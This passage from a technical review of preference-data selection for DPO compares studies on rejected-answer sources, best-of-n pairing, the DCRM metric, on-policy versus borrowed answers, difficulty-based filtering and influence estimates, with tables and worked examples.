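*Decomposing the Delta* trained an 8B Nemotron model on pairs from a 4B model in four combinations of right and wrong final answers. All four raised average mathematics accuracy, from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct over incorrect answers worked best, but the reverse also helped. The paper infers that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. That doesn't easily explain why reversed pairs help, since wrong solutions presumably contain worse reasoning on average. Some of the gain may not depend on which answer is marked better, although reversing the labels in Geng and colleagues' experiment turned a small gain into a loss.

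In the same paper, a judge rated each solution on five qualities, including factual accuracy and step coherence (whether each step follows from the last). The gap in step coherence between the two solutions in a pair most consistently predicted which pairs were useful. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps worked about as well as training on the full set of 16,500.

### Where the rejected answer should come from

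The source of the rejected answers can matter even when the chosen answers are already good. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* kept the prompts and chosen answers fixed and varied the rejected ones. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the task was to write programs. GPT-4o wrote the chosen programs, which passed all their tests. Every rejected program failed at least one test.

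The rejected answer in a pair is usually one of the student's own failed attempts. Failures from smaller models worked better for every student and took 2 to 108 times less compute to generate. The 14B student produced working programs 59.7% of the time when trained with its own failures and 63.3% of the time with those of a 1B Llama model. Mixtures of the two gave results in between.

This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that rejected answers matter little, because they varied how good the rejected answers were and not how close they were to the student's own writing. Their fine-tuning theorem predicts the result, since if a model's own samples contribute almost nothing as rejected answers, failures from elsewhere could still add something.

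In control runs, using random gibberish as the rejected answer was barely better than more fine-tuning on the chosen programs, except for the 7B student. Failed programs paired with the wrong prompts worked better than gibberish for every student, and so did the same programs with their tokens shuffled. Part of the signal therefore comes from pushing the student away from the vocabulary of poor code, and doesn't depend on the mistake in a particular program.

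The other factor was the rejected program's probability under the student model. From eight failures by the same small model, the paper selected either the more likely or the less likely ones, matched for length and share of tests passed. When a 1.5B model generated the failures, the less likely ones gave 63.1% and the more likely ones 61.9%. This seems to conflict with the squeezing effect, which is worst when the rejected answer is already improbable. However, these students had first been trained on GPT-4o's programs, and even the improbable failures were ordinary code. The finding supports rejecting plausible mistakes that the student is unlikely to make, but it doesn't extend to text that the student would never produce.

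### Picking two answers out of many

When all the candidates come from the model itself, the standard method pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that, with this method, increasing the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 did not steadily improve results for any of four models, and for Llama 3 8B Instruct the results got worse.

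To find out why, they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for each prompt's answers. From the 200 answers to each prompt, they took the best, the worst and those nearest to $\mu$, $\mu\pm\sigma$ and $\mu\pm2\sigma$. These seven answers form 21 pairs, and they made a separate training set from each kind of pair for each of the four models.

The best chosen answers were at the maximum or $\mu+2\sigma$, and the best rejected answer was at $\mu-2\sigma$ rather than the minimum. Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points above the standard method. Moving the rejected answer to $\mu+\sigma$ lowered the win rate to 34.6%.

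The pairs with the worst answer had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting. The lowest-scoring of 200 answers may well be obviously broken, and a model could then learn to avoid it without learning anything about ordinary answers.

For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the best of all $n$ samples and rejecting the worst of five picked at random. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but for normally distributed scores it lies only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean on average. It takes about 27 samples for the worst to average 2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 averages about 2.7 below. The recipe therefore rejects milder failures than those that worked best in their own experiment.

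It still worked much better than the standard method at large $n$. With 400 samples, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct was 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for best against worst. But the standard method had reached 48.2% with five samples in earlier work, so 80 times as much sampling raised the win rate by less than one point. On Arena-Hard, the gain over five samples was 2.1 points. For most projects, five to ten samples per prompt are probably enough.

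### Dividing the reward gap by the differences

A large reward gap often comes with many other differences. Huang and Goyal's metric, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), takes this into account:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-\tfrac12}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $r_\Delta$ is the external reward gap. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one answer into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair with a reward gap of 1 has a numerator of 0.23. Its score is 0.0019 if the answers differ by 100 edits and 20 nats, and 0.0003 if they differ by 500 edits and 200 nats. In Huang and Goyal's datasets, the edit distance averaged 370 to 542 and usually far exceeded the log-probability difference, so it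 largely determined the denominator.

Differences are penalised because a DPO label shows which whole answer is better but not why. The gradient pushes the model towards every feature that distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, in proportion to how consistently the feature does so. If the chosen answers are usually longer, writing more lowers the loss, whether or not length made those answers better.

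Huang and Goyal checked that models learn the differences between the answers in their training pairs. They asked GPT-4o mini to name the three most prominent differences between the answers in each pair, then did the same for a model's outputs before and after training. Differences that were common in the training pairs were also common between the two sets of outputs, both for relevant qualities such as helpfulness and for irrelevant ones such as tone. When the chosen answers always came from Gemma, they contained more emojis than the rejected ones, and the trained models also used more emojis.

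Across many training sets, average DCRM correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on its own answers, choosing the pair with the highest DCRM for each prompt, instead of the one with the largest reward gap, raised its win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%. It made no difference for Llama 2 7B, probably because that model's answers were very similar to each other. DCRM still has to include the reward gap, because without it the metric selects near-copies, and Llama 2's win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%.

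DCRM favours pairs of answers to which the reference model assigns similar probabilities, while *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* found an advantage in using unlikely answers as the rejected ones. The tasks may explain the difference. In the programming experiments, tests guaranteed that every chosen answer was right and every rejected one wrong. In open-ended chat, a reward model estimates which answer is better, and an irrelevant difference between the answers can easily affect its scores more than a small difference in quality. Training on very similar answers also risks likelihood displacement, which a high DCRM doesn't rule out.

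### The model's own answers or borrowed ones

An on-policy pair shows the model alternatives that it actually writes, but its chosen answer can be no better than the best of the model's own samples. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared on-policy pairs with UltraFeedback's borrowed answers. The same preference model labelled both. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, were:

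| Starting model | Before training | Borrowed answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B SFT | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama gained three times as much from its own answers as from borrowed ones, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from borrowed ones. After a first round on borrowed answers, however, Zephyr did better with its own, reaching 33.3% in a second round, compared with 23.8% with more borrowed data. Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages, and that a model needs varied answers in the first and good ones in the second.

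A simpler explanation is the quality of the chosen answers. Llama 3 was already better than most of the 2023 models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers, so the best of its own samples beat theirs. Zephyr's own samples were poor until the first round improved them. Phi-2's changes are too small to support either explanation.

Mixing the two sources may be better than choosing one. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with on-policy pairs, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. With worse chosen answers, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Replacing 20% brought no further gain in either case.

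Before training, a trainer can find out which source is better by using the reward model to compare the best of five samples from the model with the best borrowed answer to each prompt. If the model's own answers usually score higher, on-policy pairs are the natural default. If the borrowed answers usually score higher, fine-tuning on them takes little compute and provides a baseline that any DPO run should beat.

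A small classifier that predicts the label from length and formatting alone is also worth fitting. If it is right much more than half the time, and the task doesn't call for those features, the pairs need answers from more sources or a closer match in length and formatting.

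## Filtering pairs by difficulty

Researchers agree that preference pairs differ in difficulty but disagree on how training should account for it. Some keep only the hardest pairs, some keep only the easiest, and others keep all the pairs but train on hard and easy ones differently. Each approach has beaten standard training on the full dataset in at least one study.

### Keeping the hardest tenth

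Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, measure difficulty with a scoring model, a separate model that has already had preference training. They compute its implicit margin on every pair, sort the pairs from lowest to highest and keep the lowest 10%. Their scoring model was a Llama 3 8B model after several rounds of DPO, with its own fine-tuned checkpoint as the reference model. They then trained Tulu 3 8B SFT on the selected pairs. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

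| Dataset | Pairs | Lowest 10% | Random 10% | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The lead over a random tenth is 0.9 to 1.3 points. Any one of these leads could be noise, but all four are positive. Discarding data at random also did little harm, and on Skywork a random tenth beat the full set by 1.5 points, so beating the full set is not strong evidence for a selection rule. Selection did save time on Skywork, where scoring, selecting and training took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full set.

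Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the selected pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Models trained on the lowest 10% beat those trained on a random 10% for all four datasets, but training on the full set gave higher overall accuracy for three of them. The largest loss was on reasoning questions, where the lowest 10% of the Skywork data gave 61% accuracy and the full set gave 84%. Qi and colleagues state that their selection beat the full set in over 67.5% of cases, but it did so in only 11 of the 20 figures in their RewardBench table.

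### Where the gradient argument fails

Qi and colleagues justify their rule by arguing that the gradient weight peaks at a margin of zero, although the weight is higher for negative margins. They acknowledge this in their derivation but set negative margins aside as undesirable. However, their rule sorts pairs by signed margin, so it puts strongly negative margins ahead of those near zero.

If the scoring model's reward accuracy is 85%, then 15% of pairs have negative margins, and the 10% with the lowest margins all come from this group. Pairs with margins near zero are selected only if the accuracy is close to 90% or higher, which is hard to reach on data where human raters often disagree. A rule meant to find boundary pairs therefore probably selects mostly pairs that the scoring model ranks in the opposite order to the label.

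Another problem with the argument is that the gradient weight depends on the margin of the model being trained, while the pairs are selected using a different model's margin. The scoring model's margin is informative only if the same pairs are hard for different models. There is some evidence that they are, since three scoring models from different families selected data that gave similar RewardBench accuracies, from 74.9% to 75.9%.

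When a scoring model disagrees with a label, either of them may be wrong. Suppose the scoring model errs on a share $e$ of pairs, a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. Among the pairs on which they disagree, the share with a wrong label is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-e)}{\varepsilon(1-e)+(1-\varepsilon)e}$$

When $e$ is 20%, this share is 31% if 10% of all labels are wrong and 57% if 25% are. It exceeds one half exactly when the labels are less accurate than the scoring model. The same rule can therefore select useful corrections from one dataset and mostly labelling mistakes from another.

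One of Qi and colleagues' experiments suggests that the extreme end of the ranking is harmful. On SHP, the lowest 5% of pairs gave a reward model with 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 68.8% for a random 10%. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and the lowest 10% of UltraFeedback gave 73.3% with only a third as many.

### Keeping the easy half

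Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) propose the opposite rule in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They define a pair's learned step as the earliest training step after which its implicit margin stays above 0.4. With their beta of 0.01, the log-probability gap must by then have moved more than 40 nats towards the chosen answer. They measure the learned step only on pairs outside the training data, so the result doesn't depend on when the model saw the pair.

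Models learned 300 test pairs in a very consistent order across random seeds and training subsets, and the order was similar across four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Measuring a pair's learned step, the point in training when the model learns it, requires evaluating the model after every update, which takes too much compute for a whole dataset. Gao and colleagues therefore use validation loss, the DPO loss on a pair that the scoring model didn't train on. Validation loss and learned step had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 in each of the four models.

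Their method, Selective DPO, has three steps:

1. Split the dataset randomly in half and train one scoring model on each half with DPO. Do this three times, which gives six scoring models.
2. Score each pair with the three models that did not train on it, and average the three losses.
3. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss (half of them, for UltraFeedback) and train on them from easy to hard.

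Under a single scoring model, ranking pairs by validation loss gives the reverse of ranking them by implicit margin. Selective DPO and the rule of Qi and colleagues keep pairs from opposite ends of essentially the same scale, so different definitions of difficulty can't explain their conflict.

On UltraFeedback, the results in percent were:

| Starting model | Pairs | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
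|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B SFT | All | 12.5 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B SFT | Easiest half | 28.9 | 27.1 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B SFT | All | 15.5 | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3 8B SFT | Easiest half | 25.3 | 24.9 | 24.1 |

The headline gain of 9 to 16 points is in raw win rates. With length control, the gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their models favour longer answers. They also took the results for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper instead of running it themselves. In a separate comparison within their own setup, however, training on the easy pairs worked better for all four models and on both datasets. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as ordering them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

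Filtering out hard pairs can also remove skills. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Some of the drop came from formatting, because the model often gave the right number in a conversational style that the grader rejected. But many of the discarded pairs involved mathematics, and keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The method also takes a lot of compute, because training six scoring models on half the data each amounts to three passes through the full dataset before the final run.

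### Capacity or wrong labels

Gao and colleagues think that hard pairs hurt performance because they exceed the model's capacity. To test other explanations, they trained Mistral 7B on a cleaner dataset of 7,000 pairs, ordered from easiest to hardest. Performance fell once training reached the hard pairs, and changing the learning rate didn't prevent this. Neither did mixing random pairs into every batch, which would have helped if the model were forgetting the easy pairs. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help either, so they infer that wrong labels are not the main cause.

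The flipping test does not rule out a great deal of label noise, because flipping all of those labels could help only if more than half were wrong. If 30% were wrong before the flip, 70% were wrong after it. A more targeted version on UltraFeedback flipped only the labels that a reward model disputed, and raised length-controlled win rates by just 0.3 and 0.9 points. This is better evidence that noise is not the main cause, although the reward model probably missed some errors and introduced others.

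In the paper's examples, validation loss seems to measure how well a pair fits the dataset's dominant pattern of style as much as how complex the task is, for both the easiest and the hardest pairs. In the three easiest pairs, every rejected answer is in a giggling, childlike voice, so a model can rank them correctly by style alone. In one of the hardest pairs, the prompt asks for punctuation. The rejected answer adds it, while the chosen one adds it and continues with a long description of the scenery. Gao and colleagues consider two of the three hardest pairs mislabelled.

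The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from varying model size. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on pairs sorted from easy to hard and fitted parabolas to the win rates. Win rates peaked at 64% of the pairs for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B and 81% for the 14B. If wrong labels were the only problem, the best share should be roughly the same for every size. The peaks depend on the fit and on a reward model's judgements, so the exact percentages matter less than the trend. The trend also agrees with the earlier finding by Xiao and colleagues that the hardest prompts did the least harm to the strongest of their starting models.

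### Selecting by reward gap

Other studies rank pairs by the external reward gap. *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) reported that DPO on 20,000 pairs with large gaps reached a mean reward of 1.91, compared with 1.86 on all 80,000 pairs. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that pairs with larger and more consistent gaps gave better reward models, and extended the result to DPO.

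A reward model's mistakes could distort comparisons between easy and hard pairs. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues) avoids this problem by assuming an oracle reward model, whose scores define the true quality of an answer. Easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones, especially with smaller models, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute. Errors in the reward model therefore don't fully explain the advantage of easier pairs, which also persisted with noisy estimates of the rewards.

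Wibisono and colleagues report the same result for GRPO, where other studies have favoured harder data. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that the hardest examples worked best because their outcomes kept varying during training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) got the best average scores from medium-difficulty examples, while training only on hard ones lowered the average by 1 to 11 points compared with the full set. Both studies measure difficulty by how often a model solves a problem, not by how far apart two answers are.

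*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) favours pairs with large measured reward gaps because this compensates for noise, which shrinks the gap a model learns. Suppose a pair has a true reward gap of 2, so the better answer should win 88% of comparisons. If noise adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability, the better answer wins only 74% of the time, and a model fitted to the labels would learn a gap of 1.05. With a true gap of 6, the same noise raises the share of wrong labels only from 0.2% to 0.9%.

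They also ran the most direct comparison of selection rules. They ranked pairs by the external reward gap and, separately, by the implicit margin of a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 pairs from the top, the middle or the bottom of each ranking. These are win rates on a summarisation task, a dialogue task and AlpacaEval, as judged by GPT-4:

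| Selection | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Implicit margin, highest | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin, lowest | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| External gap, highest | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External gap, near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| External gap, lowest | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Both measures high | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
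| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on pairs with margins near zero gave results 3 to 10 points worse than training on random pairs. Training on pairs with the lowest margins, which sorting by signed implicit margin puts first, gave far worse results on every task. Choosing the pairs with the highest values of a single measure was also unreliable, because it did worse than random selection on summaries with one measure and on dialogue with the other.

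The training curves also count against a simple capacity explanation. Loss fell about as fast on the lowest-margin pairs as on the highest-margin ones, and stayed high only on pairs with margins near zero. The model could learn the pairs with negative margins, but learning them made its answers worse.

Deng and colleagues' own rule, BeeS, requires a pair to look good on both measures. It converts each margin into a probability between 0 and 1 that the label is right, and combines two such probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ as

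$$\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.79, less than the 0.84 for a pair with 0.7 on both. Any pair that scores 0 on one measure goes to the bottom of the list unless the other measure is certain. (The formula treats the two measures as independent evidence, and Deng and colleagues found that they were only weakly correlated.)

BeeS raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 19.5% using a tenth of UltraFeedback, compared with 17.3% for the full set and 12.3% for a random tenth. The same experiment suggests that stronger models can make better use of hard pairs. Selecting pairs of very similar answers beat random selection by 1.6 points for a model with only basic fine-tuning, but by 5.5 points for Meta's instruction-tuned version. In a separate test, selection raised Qwen2.5 7B's length-controlled win rate by 6.5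 points compared with the full set, but the 14B model's by only 0.2.

### Training hard pairs differently

A trainer who doesn't want to discard hard pairs can change how the model learns from them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures difficulty by the gap between the two ratings that come with the dataset, which requires no extra computation. Its method, MixDPO, first trains on the easy pairs with DPO, from the largest gap down. It then fine-tunes on only the chosen answers of the pairs with a gap below 0.5, which make up about a tenth of UltraFeedback. Pairs of similar answers are prone to likelihood displacement, and fine-tuning avoids it.

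The results for Llama 3 8B, in percent, were mixed:

| Training | Length-controlled | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after fine-tuning | 3.7 | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |

MixDPO led on AlpacaEval 2 but did worse than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, although Pang and colleagues describe it as consistently better. In the same comparison, Selective DPO beat ordinary DPO only when the score was not adjusted for length.

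Several other results suggest that fine-tuning on hard pairs helps only in a narrow range of settings. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, which sends half of the dataset to fine-tuning, lowered the length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 3.8%, no better than before preference training. Fine-tuning on all the chosen answers was even worse. When Pang and colleagues simulated rating errors by swapping the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest, the win rate fell to 8.7%, slightly below ordinary DPO. This drop shows that either the choice of pairs for the last stage matters a great deal or results vary widely between runs, although they present it as evidence of robustness.

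Reweighting keeps every pair in the DPO loss. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, trains a reward model on the preference pairs and multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w(h) = \frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

Here $h$ is the external reward gap, and $c$ decreases as the gap grows, from above 1 for small gaps to below 1 for gaps larger than a threshold $\tau$. If the policy could fit each pair exactly, its implicit margin on a close pair would be $c\,h$ instead of $h$. The aim is to learn more from close pairs and less from obvious ones. When the gap is below $-\tau$, the weight is fixed at 1 to keep training stable.

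The method barely amplifies any pairs. Its main effect is to give almost no weight to pairs on which the reward model rejects the label. With $c$ at its highest tested value of about 4 and a threshold of 7, a pair with a gap of 2 has a weight of 1.13 if the reward model agrees with the label, but 0.003 if it disagrees ($h = -2$).

Rho tested reweighting by training Gemma 3 270M to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment model providing rewards from −3 to 3. When the model had written both answers in every pair, the mean reward was 1.62 with DPO and 2.23 with reweighting. When one answer was always a real negative review, which made the pairs much easier, the means were 1.48 and 1.95. In an ablation, most of the gain came from amplifying the close pairs.

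But true gaps in this experiment can't exceed 6, so a threshold of 7 treats every pair as close. Multiplying all the targets by a constant $c$ has the same effect as dividing beta by $c$. Rho kept beta at 0.1 for every method, so a DPO run with a lower beta might have produced much of the same gain. The study is therefore weak evidence that close pairs in particular deserve more weight. Rho also notes that larger models and human labels remain untested.

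### Six pairs under each rule

The invented pairs below show how much the rules differ. The validation loss comes from the implicit margin, and the last column gives Rho's weight with the settings above.

| Pair | Rating gap | External reward gap | Implicit margin | Validation loss | Rho's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear and already learned | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 1.05 |
| B: clear but not learned | 3.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1.70 | 1.08 |
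| C: near-tie | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.14 |
| D: wrong label | 1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 2.13 | 0.003 |
| E: chosen answer longer but no better | 0.25 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| F: small but real difference | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.22 |

If each filter may keep two pairs, no two filters agree:

| Rule | Keeps |
|---|---|
| Lowest implicit margin (Qi and colleagues) | B, D |
| Implicit margin nearest zero | C, F |
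| Lowest validation loss (Gao and colleagues) | A, E |
| Largest external reward gap (Wibisono and colleagues) | A, B |
| Both margins high (Deng and colleagues) | A, F |

MixDPO would train on A, B, D and F with DPO and fine-tune on the chosen answers of C and E. (For the combined rule, the table converts margins from −3 to 3 into probabilities from 0 to 1.)

The model can probably learn the most from B, because the label is clear and the model gets it wrong. The implicit margin can't distinguish B from D, and filtering by validation loss discards both. The external gap separates B from D but ranks A, which the model already knows, even higher. Huang, Wu and colleagues point out in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* that the two margins often produce contradictory evaluations of the same data. They propose alignment potential, a measure that combines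 both margins to estimate how far the model's current implicit margin is from where it should be. Its simplest form, the external gap minus the implicit margin, would keep B and F.

### What could explain the conflict

The six main studies differ in almost every aspect of their design:

| Study | Difficulty measure | Scoring model | Favours | Share kept | Model trained | Label noise | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
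| Qi and colleagues | Implicit margin | Separate 8B model after DPO | Hard | 10% | 8B | Not varied | Full set, random 10% |
| Gao and colleagues | Validation loss | Six copies of the model being trained | Easy | 50% | 3B to 14B | Flipped labels | Full set |
| Wibisono and colleagues | External reward gap | Oracle reward model | Easy | 20% | Several sizes | Noisy rewards | Full set |
| Deng and colleagues | Both margins | 8B reward model and 3B model after DPO | Easy | 10% | 3B to 14B | Theory only | Full set, random subset |
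| Pang and colleagues | Rating gap | Ratings in the dataset | Both | 100% | 7B and 8B | Swapped a tenth | Full set |
| Rho | External reward gap | Reward model trained on the pairs | Both | 100% | 0.27B | Simulated raters | DPO with one beta |

The clearest test concerns **the sign of the margin**. "Hard" pairs include both near-ties and pairs with a negative margin, where a scoring model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. Deng and colleagues found that near-ties were slightly worse than random data and negative-margin pairs were much worse. Studies that combine the two groups can therefore reach different conclusions depending on the proportion of each.

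Experiments have also tested the effect of model capacity directly. Gao and colleagues found that the best share of pairs to train on rose with model size, and Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs had the largest advantage in smaller models. Size alone can't explain the main conflict, since Qi and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters and Gao and colleagues found the opposite with models of 7 to 9 billion. But the training before DPO may matter as much as size. Qi and colleagues started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had much more extensive fine-tuning than the models Gao and colleagues used, which had been fine-tuned only on the chat dataset UltraChat.

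The share of pairs kept makes some comparisons unfair. Qi and colleagues tested Selective DPO as a baseline, and it never beat random selection on the length-controlled measure. But they kept only 10% of the pairs, while Gao and colleagues, who published the method, keep half and warn that keeping too few leaves only the simplest examples. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as selecting by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, whereas the published rule uses validation loss.

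**The scoring model** is the most plausible explanation that hasn't been properly tested. Gao and colleagues and Deng and colleagues trained theirs on the dataset they were filtering. When such a model rejects a label, the label contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data and is likely to be wrong. Qi and colleagues used a model with preferences from elsewhere, so a disagreement may mean that the dataset contains something new. They compared three scoring models, but this doesn't test the explanation because none of the three was trained on the dataset being filtered. The choice of scoring model does matter in other settings. Gao and colleagues found that selecting data for a 7B model worked less well with a 3B model's ranking than with the 7B model's own. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* estimated the influence of individual pairs and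 found that a pair that benefits one model may harm another.

Label noise could also reverse the result, as the calculation above showed, but nobody has varied it while comparing the two ends of the ranking. Beta might also contribute. After the log-probability gap has moved 100 nats towards the chosen answer, an easy pair still has a weight of 0.27 if beta is 0.01, but almost none if beta is 0.1. A low beta therefore lets a model keep learning from easy pairs. When Deng and colleagues lowered beta to 0.01, training on 3,000 selected pairs matched training on the full dataset, which was 20 times as large.

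A decisive experiment would fix the starting model, the dataset and the share of pairs selected, then compare training on the pairs with the lowest, middle and highest margins. It would score the margins with two models, one trained on that dataset and one trained on other data, and repeat the comparison with a known fraction of labels flipped. Until someone runs it, the case for easy pairs is stronger, because more studies support it, the effects are larger, and it holds when the true rewards are known. The evidence for selecting the lowest margins is a lead of about one point over random selection.

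### Choosing a filter

The safest pairs to remove are those that both a reward model and a preference-trained scoring model reject, but someone should read about 100 of them first. If 70 have the wrong label, the true share is probably between 61% and 79%, and training on the group would push the model in the wrong direction. If only 20 are wrong, the group contains many pairs like B, and correcting the wrong labels makes more sense than discarding the whole group.

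Pairs whose two answers are rated almost equally matter less. When Pang and colleagues ran DPO on 2,000 pairs with identical ratings, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B fell from 3.7% to 2.7% or 2.9%, depending on whether both answers were good or both were poor. Removing such pairs shortens training with little loss in performance.

As with choosing prompts, any stricter filter should beat a random subset of the same size. Without that control, a gain over the full dataset may come from shorter training. The comparison should include a length-controlled win rate and a task with checkable answers, because filtering for easy pairs can lengthen a model's answers and remove most of the mathematics from its training data.

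## Scoring pairs by their effect on held-out preferences

A pair's difficulty is only a proxy for whether training on it improves the model on pairs it hasn't seen. The direct way to measure this is to train the model once on the whole dataset and once without the pair, then compare the two models' losses on a held-out validation set. The difference is the pair's leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for every pair in a dataset of 60,000 would take 60,001 training runs, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients and call the estimate influence.

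### From retraining to a dot product

Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $n$ examples. Giving one example $d$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ moves that minimum. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, review the method and give the rate of movement as

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(d)$$

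The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the other examples hold the parameters in place and one example can hardly move them. Removing an example amounts to giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$. Multiplying the movement by the gradient of the validation loss gives the change in that loss:

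$$-\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(d)$$

A negative value means the example helps. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, the main study of influence in DPO, drops the minus sign, so a high score predicts a lower validation loss. The scores below follow that convention.

Inverting $H$ exactly is infeasible for a model with billions of parameters. A common shortcut replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. Influence is then the dot product of the two gradients. One small gradient step of size $\eta$ on the pair lowers the validation loss by about $\eta$ times this dot product.

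For DPO, let $\delta = s_w - s_l$ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability minus that of the rejected one. With $m$ for the implicit margin and $V$ validation pairs, influence becomes

$$\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big\langle \frac1V\sum_{j}\sigma(-m_j)\,\delta_j,\; \delta\Big\rangle$$

The average over validation pairs is the direction in which the model still has to move. A training pair scores high if the model hasn't learned it yet and the pair's $\delta$ is long and points in that direction.

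Take a model with two parameters, a beta of 0.1 and two validation pairs, both with a margin of zero, whose gradient differences are (4, 0) and (2, 2). Each has a weight of 0.5, so the validation direction is (1.5, 0.5). Here are four invented training pairs:

| Pair | $\delta$ | Weight | Dot product | Influence, identity | Influence, with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.50 | 3.5 | 0.0175 | 0.0100 |
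| B, like A but already learned | (2, 1) | 0.12 | 3.5 | 0.0042 | 0.0024 |
| C | (−1, 3) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.0125 |
| D, A with its label flipped | (−2, −1) | 0.50 | −3.5 | −0.0175 | −0.0100 |

Flipping a label reverses the direction of the push, so a strongly negative score can point to a labelling error. The last column restores the Hessian, with a curvature of 3 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. C goes from useless to the most helpful of the four pairs because most of its push is in the second direction, where the curvature is lower and a single pair can move the parameters furthest.

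### How good the estimate is

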